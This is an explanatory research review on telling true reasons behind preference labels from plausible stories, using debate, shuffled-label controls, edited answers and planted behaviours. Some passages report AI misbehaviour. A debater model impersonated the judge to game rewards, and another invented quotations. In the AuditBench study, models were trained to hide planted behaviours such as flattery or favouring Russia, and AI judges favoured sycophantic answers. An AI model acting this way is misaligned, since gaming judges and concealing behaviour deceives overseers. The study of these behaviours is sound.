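Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed high as training continued. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

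With Bob in the debate, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts. Bob often pointed out steps she had skipped. But he also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and by the end of training he rarely conceded, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew very long, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. The main experiments needed limits of up to 150 words to prevent this.

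When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob behaved worse, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge. So a rebuttal can be useful in training with a weak judge, even though rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

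In one of the less successful variants, the judge saw two solutions and chose the one it considered better, as in preference labeling, with no critic. This judge was exploited even faster during training than the judge that saw one solution at a time, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

In another test, the researchers trained Bob directly on the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Debate rewards getting a judge to accept an answer, which is a different skill from recognizing the right one.

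If a judge's verdict decided the winner of a debate about an annotator's reason, training would favour whichever explanation the judge found most plausible. In maths, researchers could detect bluffing by comparing the verdicts with the true answers. Nobody has a list of true reasons for an ordinary preference dataset, so a debater that had learned to bluff about annotators might go unnoticed.

### Debates that change the judge

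In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. The 507 human judges assessed claims about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about them, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements over three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn.

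People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028), but did not clearly change after consultancy (51.25 to 48.75 percent). The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence. But that group also had more room to improve, because it started below 50 percent.

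AI judges had mixed results. These are for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate. Gemma, a small model, was less accurate than random guessing after a debate.

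The researchers also told some AI judges what to believe about the general subject. During the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when it was given a true belief, but fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was given a false one. The debate seems to have pushed it slightly further towards the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from about 4 to 20 percent when given a false belief. Some of this may reflect how the models handled their instructions, which were to argue from the assigned viewpoint but abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

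Debate can be useful for reaching correct verdicts because it changes annotators' minds, but those changes are a source of error for someone trying to learn why an annotator chose an answer. Suppose an annotator picks the three-week answer about eggs because it is short. After reading a debate, the annotator switches to the one-week answer and writes that three weeks is unsafe. That reason may accurately explain the new choice, but it doesn't explain why the annotator first picked the three-week answer.

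The error is harder to notice when the choice stays the same. An annotator who picked A for its length may read the debate, pick A again, and sincerely cite the storage time. Comparing the two labels would not reveal this change. Ericsson and Simon's warning about verbal reports applies because a debate directs people to information they might never have considered on their own. Some participants in Wu's experiment used only what was on the page to justify answers they had rejected, and a debate would also give them well-written justifications.

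Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting the label and the stated reason before anyone reads a debate, and keeping them separate from anything collected afterwards. They could also show the debate to a random half of the annotators, then give everyone new pairs to label. If the two halves choose differently, the debate changed what its readers valued or believed, or at least what they noticed.

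In a similar test, Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate about one claim, then asked them about a different claim on the same subject. For example, a person who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might get a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.56 percent before the debate and 58.43 percent after it, almost the same final score as when the question matched the debate. This hints that people had revised a broader belief, but the result wasn't significantly better than guessing.

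Labels given after a debate may still be better for training a chatbot to follow people's informed judgement, provided the debate informed people and didn't just wear them down. But these labels belong in a separate dataset, because mixing them with the original labels would combine choices made for different reasons, and an analyst would then look for one explanation of both.

### Debaters who commit to predictions

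A better debate about reasons would require each debater to name the reason behind a set of labels, then use that reason to predict which answers the same annotator would prefer in pairs whose labels neither debater had seen. None of these experiments did this, and it may be that no published study has.

On the raw-chicken question, for example, a debater who thought accuracy drove the annotator's choice would expect them to pick the short, correct answer, while one who thought length did would expect them to pick the longer one. Each debater would state a probability and, once the annotator had chosen, receive the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for it. Persuading a judge would not improve either debater's score.

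Debate could also help to find informative pairs, because each debater would want to propose a pair on which the other's prediction would fail. This matters when two explanations agree on the pairs already available. A debater who attributed the preference to length and one who attributed it to safety advice would make the same prediction about the chicken pair. To settle their argument, they would need a pair such as a long answer with no safety advice and a short one that is mostly safety advice.

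## How can a recovered reason be told from a plausible story?

Predicting new choices is one of several tests of a recovered reason. A false story can fit the labels by luck, or because it usually favours the same answer as the real reason. It can also seem to fit because the executor applying it falls back on its own preferences, or because someone wrote it to suit choices already made. Tests on existing labels mostly catch stories that fit by luck. Collecting new choices takes more work but catches more false stories.

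### Forty lucky principles

A long list of candidate principles, or of reasons produced by a debate, will include some that fit the labels by chance. A principle that is unrelated to the labels and applies to 50 pairs has about a one in ten chance of matching the labels on at least 60 percent of them. Among 400 such principles, about 40 will do that well, and about one will reach 70 percent. If a language model wrote each principle after reading a real pair, the ones that fit by chance will also sound sensible.

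If the 40 principles are each tested on 50 held-out pairs, only about four will reach 60 percent again. But this test also discards good principles, because one that is right 60 percent of the time in the long run will reach 60 percent on 50 pairs only slightly more than half the time. Larger samples help with both problems. With 500 pairs per principle, one that is right only by chance would reach 60 percent about once in 200,000 tries.

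Held-out pairs lose their value if a researcher checks 20 versions of a constitution on them and keeps the best. A shuffled-label control measures how much luck the whole search can produce:

1. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which answer to mark as preferred. If several people labelled the same pair, keep or swap all their labels together, so that they agree with one another as often as before.
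2. Run the entire method on the shuffled labels, from writing the principles to filtering them.
3. Record how well the resulting constitution fits the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this 19 times and compare the results with the run on the real labels.

If the real labels contained no pattern, their run would score highest of the 20 only one time in 20. Suppose the constitution written from the real labels matches 66 percent of them. If the shuffled runs reach only 57 to 63 percent, the method has found a pattern, but if several of them also reach 66 percent, it may have found none.

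Step 2 matters because the search can find a constitution that fits the labels by luck. The finished constitution would match only about half of any newly shuffled labels, and comparing against that figure would make 66 percent look more impressive than it is. Findeis and colleagues flipped every label, which differs from shuffling because flipped labels still contain the original pattern in reverse.

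Reading the shuffled constitutions is also a useful check. If people can't tell which of the 20 constitutions came from the real labels, that constitution's plausibility is no evidence that it is right.

A constitution that passes these checks may still capture the wrong pattern, such as a preference for longer answers instead of accurate ones. A useless constitution can also pass if the AI judge applying it relies on its own preferences, so researchers need the judge's score without a constitution for comparison.

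### Rivals that fit as well

Comparing two reasons by their total accuracy can hide how little evidence separates them. Suppose "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more complete answer" each match about two-thirds of the labels on 1,000 pairs of answers, but favour different answers in only 60 pairs. The other 940 can't help to choose between the two reasons. If length is right in 33 of the 60 and completeness in 27, that is only weak evidence for length, because 60 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven just over half the time.

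There are usually far more rival explanations than anyone tests. From 30 candidate principles, a program can form 142,506 different lists of five, and many of them may fit almost equally well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same death. If a program reports only the best list, readers can't see how well the others fit. The program could instead collect every list within one percentage point of the best and count how often each principle appears. A principle that appears in nearly all of them is harder to replace than one that appears in a third.

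Researchers can also rerun the method with different samples of pairs or a different language model. A reason that disappears when either changes is suspect. Clifford and colleagues compared two PRISM constitutions that would do badly on this test, since they fitted the labels about equally well but described the annotators quite differently.

A reason can recur across samples and models and still be wrong. If accurate answers are longer throughout the dataset, accuracy and length will be confounded in every sample. Different language models may also propose the same false explanation, because they learned from similar human writing about why people like things.

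### Changing one thing

New pairs of answers can separate reasons that are confounded in the original pairs. Suppose the longer answer won 65 percent of the original comparisons, and a researcher wants to know whether annotators wanted length or completeness. The researcher pads 200 answers with words that add no information, so "Up to one week" might become "Up to one week, or in other words no more than seven days." The added length roughly matches the length difference in the original pairs, and the annotators compare each padded answer with the plain one.

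The padded answers should win about 65 percent of the time if the reason is "longer wins," but no more than 50 percent if it is "more complete wins," and perhaps less if the padding annoys people.

Suppose they win 104 of the 200 comparisons, or 52 percent. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The result is nearly four standard errors below 65 percent, so it rejects "longer wins". It is also close to 50 percent, as "more complete wins" predicts.

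But that doesn't prove that completeness was the reason, because "more accurate wins" makes the same prediction about padding. Annotators might also like length and dislike repetition, so that the two effects cancel out. To test completeness more directly, the researcher could add a missing fact to each answer and cut other words to keep the length the same. The edited answers should win if annotators were choosing for completeness, and tie if they were choosing for length.

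Whoever gave the original labels must also judge the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed edited pairs to three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and to people. The prompts contained opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The AI judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. By this test, sycophancy would help explain the AI judges' labels but not the people's.

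### Rewriting changes other things too

Padding is fairly easy to add to a text, but changing most other properties requires rewriting it, and a language model rarely changes only one thing when it rewrites. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews and found that it corrected spelling mistakes without being asked.

To see how much this mattered, they chose a property that shouldn't affect a review's score, whether it starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one misspelled review beginning with "It" a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

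Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with "It" again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. For an answer that originally has the property, they calculate

effect of the property = R(answer rewritten twice) − R(answer rewritten once)

where R is the reward model's score. Here the effect is zero, as it should be. For an answer that originally lacks the property, they subtract in the opposite order. Changes that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite cancel out. In another review, it turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" to get a vowel at the start, and then into "My ex-girlfriend" to remove it. The couple had split up in both rewrites, so their separation didn't affect the comparison.

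Across the whole set of reviews, using a single rewrite made an initial vowel seem to lower the score more as the researchers added more typos. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property being tested. Completeness could easily break the first assumption. If GPT-4o adds words when it makes an answer more complete and cuts them when it makes one less complete, the two rewrites still differ in length, so the estimated effect of completeness includes the effect of length. Researchers also have no objective measure of whether a rewrite changed the right thing, so they have to read a sample and judge.

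In real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects for length with their corrected estimates than by simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. But some of the bias may be real, since the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested with the same double rewriting still preferred the more verbose version 60.1 percent of the time.

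Editing can also change how much a property affects people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for lists was much stronger in edited pairs than in ordinary training data, while their preference for jargon was weaker. They suggest that a property is easier to notice when little else differs. An annotator might choose by formatting in an edited pair but overlook it in an ordinary one.

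### Adding the reason and taking it away

Another safeguard is to edit both answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose properties that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A language model then added each property to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the property was a reason for the difference, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

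Changing a single word can alter some of the properties. For example, one answer to a question about a model's future performance begins "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and its more assertive version begins "You should expect".

He and colleagues tested three reasons for each of 300 pairs, using three reward models. The ranges cover the different reward models and, in the last row, different explainers:

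| Source of the reasons | Adding it raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of properties | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Explainers trained on the results of earlier edits | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's reasons failed at least one of the edits. Training helped, but more than half of the trained explainers' reasons still failed. Some of the failed reasons may have been right, since a clumsy edit can make an answer worse in ways unrelated to the reason.

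Passing on a single pair is also weak evidence, because edits that moved the score up or down at random would succeed in both directions about a quarter of the time. The evidence for a reason is much stronger if the edits work across many pairs, as in the padding example.

A false explanation can still pass a test that uses edited responses if the edits always change the real reason for the preference too. For example, if every rewrite that adds warmth also adds agreement with the user, annotators who like agreement will appear to like warmth.

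### Planting a reason and looking for it

Nobody knows the true reasons behind ordinary labels, so these tests can't show how often a method finds them. Researchers can measure this by creating labels from a known reason and checking whether the method recovers it, as with the labels built around cats and lemon ice cream.

Larger experiments of this kind plant behaviours in language models instead of reasons in labels. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, teams of people investigated a model that the researchers had secretly trained to pursue reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this. It replaces the human teams with an AI investigator so that the exercise can be repeated many times.

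Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flattered the user, some expressed scepticism about AI regulation, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit their behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

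The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many passages for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Testing a method on only the easiest group would make it look much more effective than it is.

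Several failures involved plausible but false explanations. When the researchers altered models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. One planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy. An analyst who finds enthusiastic answers winning in a preference dataset could easily make the same mistake.

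The scoring is also generous, because a method that lists one true principle and nine false ones would count as a success. A developer who wanted to correct the labels wouldn't know which of the ten to act on.

### Would it find a natural reason?

Recovering planted reasons shows what a method can do, but doesn't confirm any particular reason it finds in ordinary labels. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small part of a model in a way researchers can detect. A behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model.

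Planted labels are often too easy a test for a similar reason. In the cats-and-lemon dataset, one clear preference decided each label. A natural reason might decide only one choice in twenty, and might nearly always occur with another feature. Researchers could make the test more realistic by having the planted reason decide only a small share of the labels, or by planting it with a confounded feature. They could also plant nothing and count how many reasons the method still reports.

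It's also important to check that the labels reflect the planted reason. If a formula generates the labels, the reason is certain, but a labeller may not follow instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma produced labels under the constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

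This weight is a correlation, so Gemma may have been favouring something that tends to accompany sycophancy. But Gemma's instructions clearly aren't a reliable guide to its reasons. If a method recovered "prefer the answer that agrees with the user" from these labels, an evaluation that used the written constitution as ground truth would mark a possibly correct answer wrong.

### Can someone else use the reason?

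A person who knows why an annotator chose one answer should be better at predicting the annotator's other choices. Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it lets a reader predict a system's decisions. A researcher could test a recovered reason by showing it to readers with new pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair the annotator picked.

The readers' own preferences complicate the result, as an executor's do. Suppose readers predict 66 percent of an annotator's choices without any reason, 70 percent with a reason recovered from a different annotator, and 71 percent with the reason recovered from this one. Then most of the five-point gain came from something general, such as reading the answers more carefully, and the annotator's own reason added only about one point.

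The pairs also have to be new, because predicting an unseen choice is much harder to fake. He and colleagues tested whether a reason indicated which answer the reward model had originally preferred. GPT-4o's reasons did so 75 to 79 percent of the time, although only 35 to 38 percent of them passed the edits in both directions. GPT-4o had explained these same pairs, so it could have written its reasons to fit the known results.

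Some of the new pairs should also be ones for which the leading explanations predict different labels, as accuracy and length do on the question about raw chicken.

A developer can also use a recovered reason to repair a reward model. In one study, He and colleagues used explanations of 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to identify six suspected biases, including padding and needlessly formal language. They added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model on the results. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so knowing the biases added about 2.5 points.

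### True reasons that lead nowhere

A correct reason can still fail in use, as with Arunkumar's example of a family barred from public housing on two separate grounds. Arunkumar could measure this exactly because the decisions came from rules rather than human judgement. He wrote programs for seven sets of rules covering food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to computer systems. For any refusal, a program could try every change to the facts cited in an explanation and check whether any of those changes reversed the decision.

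If several reasons are each enough for a refusal, an explanation shows the applicant how to reverse the decision only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. For example, a family refused both for having too many assets and for owning a home needs to be told about both. If all the reasons depend on one shared fact, changing that fact is enough.

Whether an explanation was true barely predicted whether it would help. Among refusals with several reasons, whether an explanation cited a real reason predicted its usefulness with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

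AI judges had the same difficulty when asked whether the explanation was correct. They rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so the second question works well only with a capable judge.

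Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking the model for every rule that caused the refusal, also raised the rate of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent.

It may also help to ask annotators for every consideration that would have been enough to decide their choice. Someone who would have chosen the one-week egg answer for either its accuracy or its safety advice may mention only accuracy. Knowing both reasons would give a researcher a better idea of what to edit. The annotator's answer would still be a self-report, so the researcher would need to make the edits and collect new labels to check it.

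Arunkumar's measure is optimistic because it counts an explanation as useful if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation never suggests. It counted 25 to 34 percent of explanations from three smaller models as useful. When he tested the specific changes those models recommended, only 17 to 21 percent of the same explanations led to approval.

### When the fit is good and the expert disagrees

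An explanation can also fit a system's decisions while making little sense to an expert. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two programs, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages behind its predictions.

They measured the fit by deleting text and recording p, the classifier's confidence in its original prediction:

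sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(selected passages only)]

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected passages)

Suppose the classifier is 90 percent confident given the full text, 80 percent confident given only the selected passages, and 40 percent confident with those passages removed. Sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.5. Negative differences count as zero, and the researchers rescale both scores by comparison with a blank text.

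| Method | Sufficiency (rescaled) | Comprehensiveness (rescaled) | Cases where the expert rejected the passages on both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |

A legal expert read only the selected passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and were enough to establish one. MaRC scored far better than random selection on both measures of fit, but the expert usually rejected its passages. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Passages that another legal expert had picked were much more convincing, and were mostly whole paragraphs that kept the events in order.

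Despite the disagreement, MaRC may have been right about the classifier, which might have relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer. In that case, the explanation is faithful and the classifier has bad reasons. But deleting most of a document leaves a strange text, and the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it processes a normal one. Other deletion measures in the study ranked the methods differently, which is another reason for caution.

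Only one expert judged the passages, and only for ten cases, so the exact counts could easily change. The passages also explain a classifier's predictions, and the court's own reasons may be quite different.

### Which test catches which mistake

The table shows which kinds of false story each test can expose. The entries for the planted-reason test describe what a researcher can learn about a method, because that test can't confirm a reason found in ordinary labels.

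| Test | Chance fit | Confounding | Executor's own preferences | After-the-fact invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out and shuffled labels | Yes | No | Only with a run that has no constitution | Only if the story fails to predict held-out labels |
| Rival reasons and repeated runs | Partly, since lucky reasons tend to disappear | Only if the rivals disagree on enough pairs | Partly, if the executor changes too | Partly, since different models may invent the same story |
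| Edited answers | Yes, with enough new labels | Yes, unless the edit also changes the real reason | Yes, if the original labeller judges the pairs | Yes, if changing the stated property leaves the choices unchanged |
| Planted reasons | Yes, if some datasets have no planted reason | Yes, if the researcher also plants a confounded feature | Yes, if the planted reason opposes those preferences | Yes, because the researcher knows the true reason |
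| Prediction by a reader | Yes, on enough new pairs | Only on pairs where the rivals disagree | Only by comparison with readers given no reason | Only if the story fails to predict new choices |
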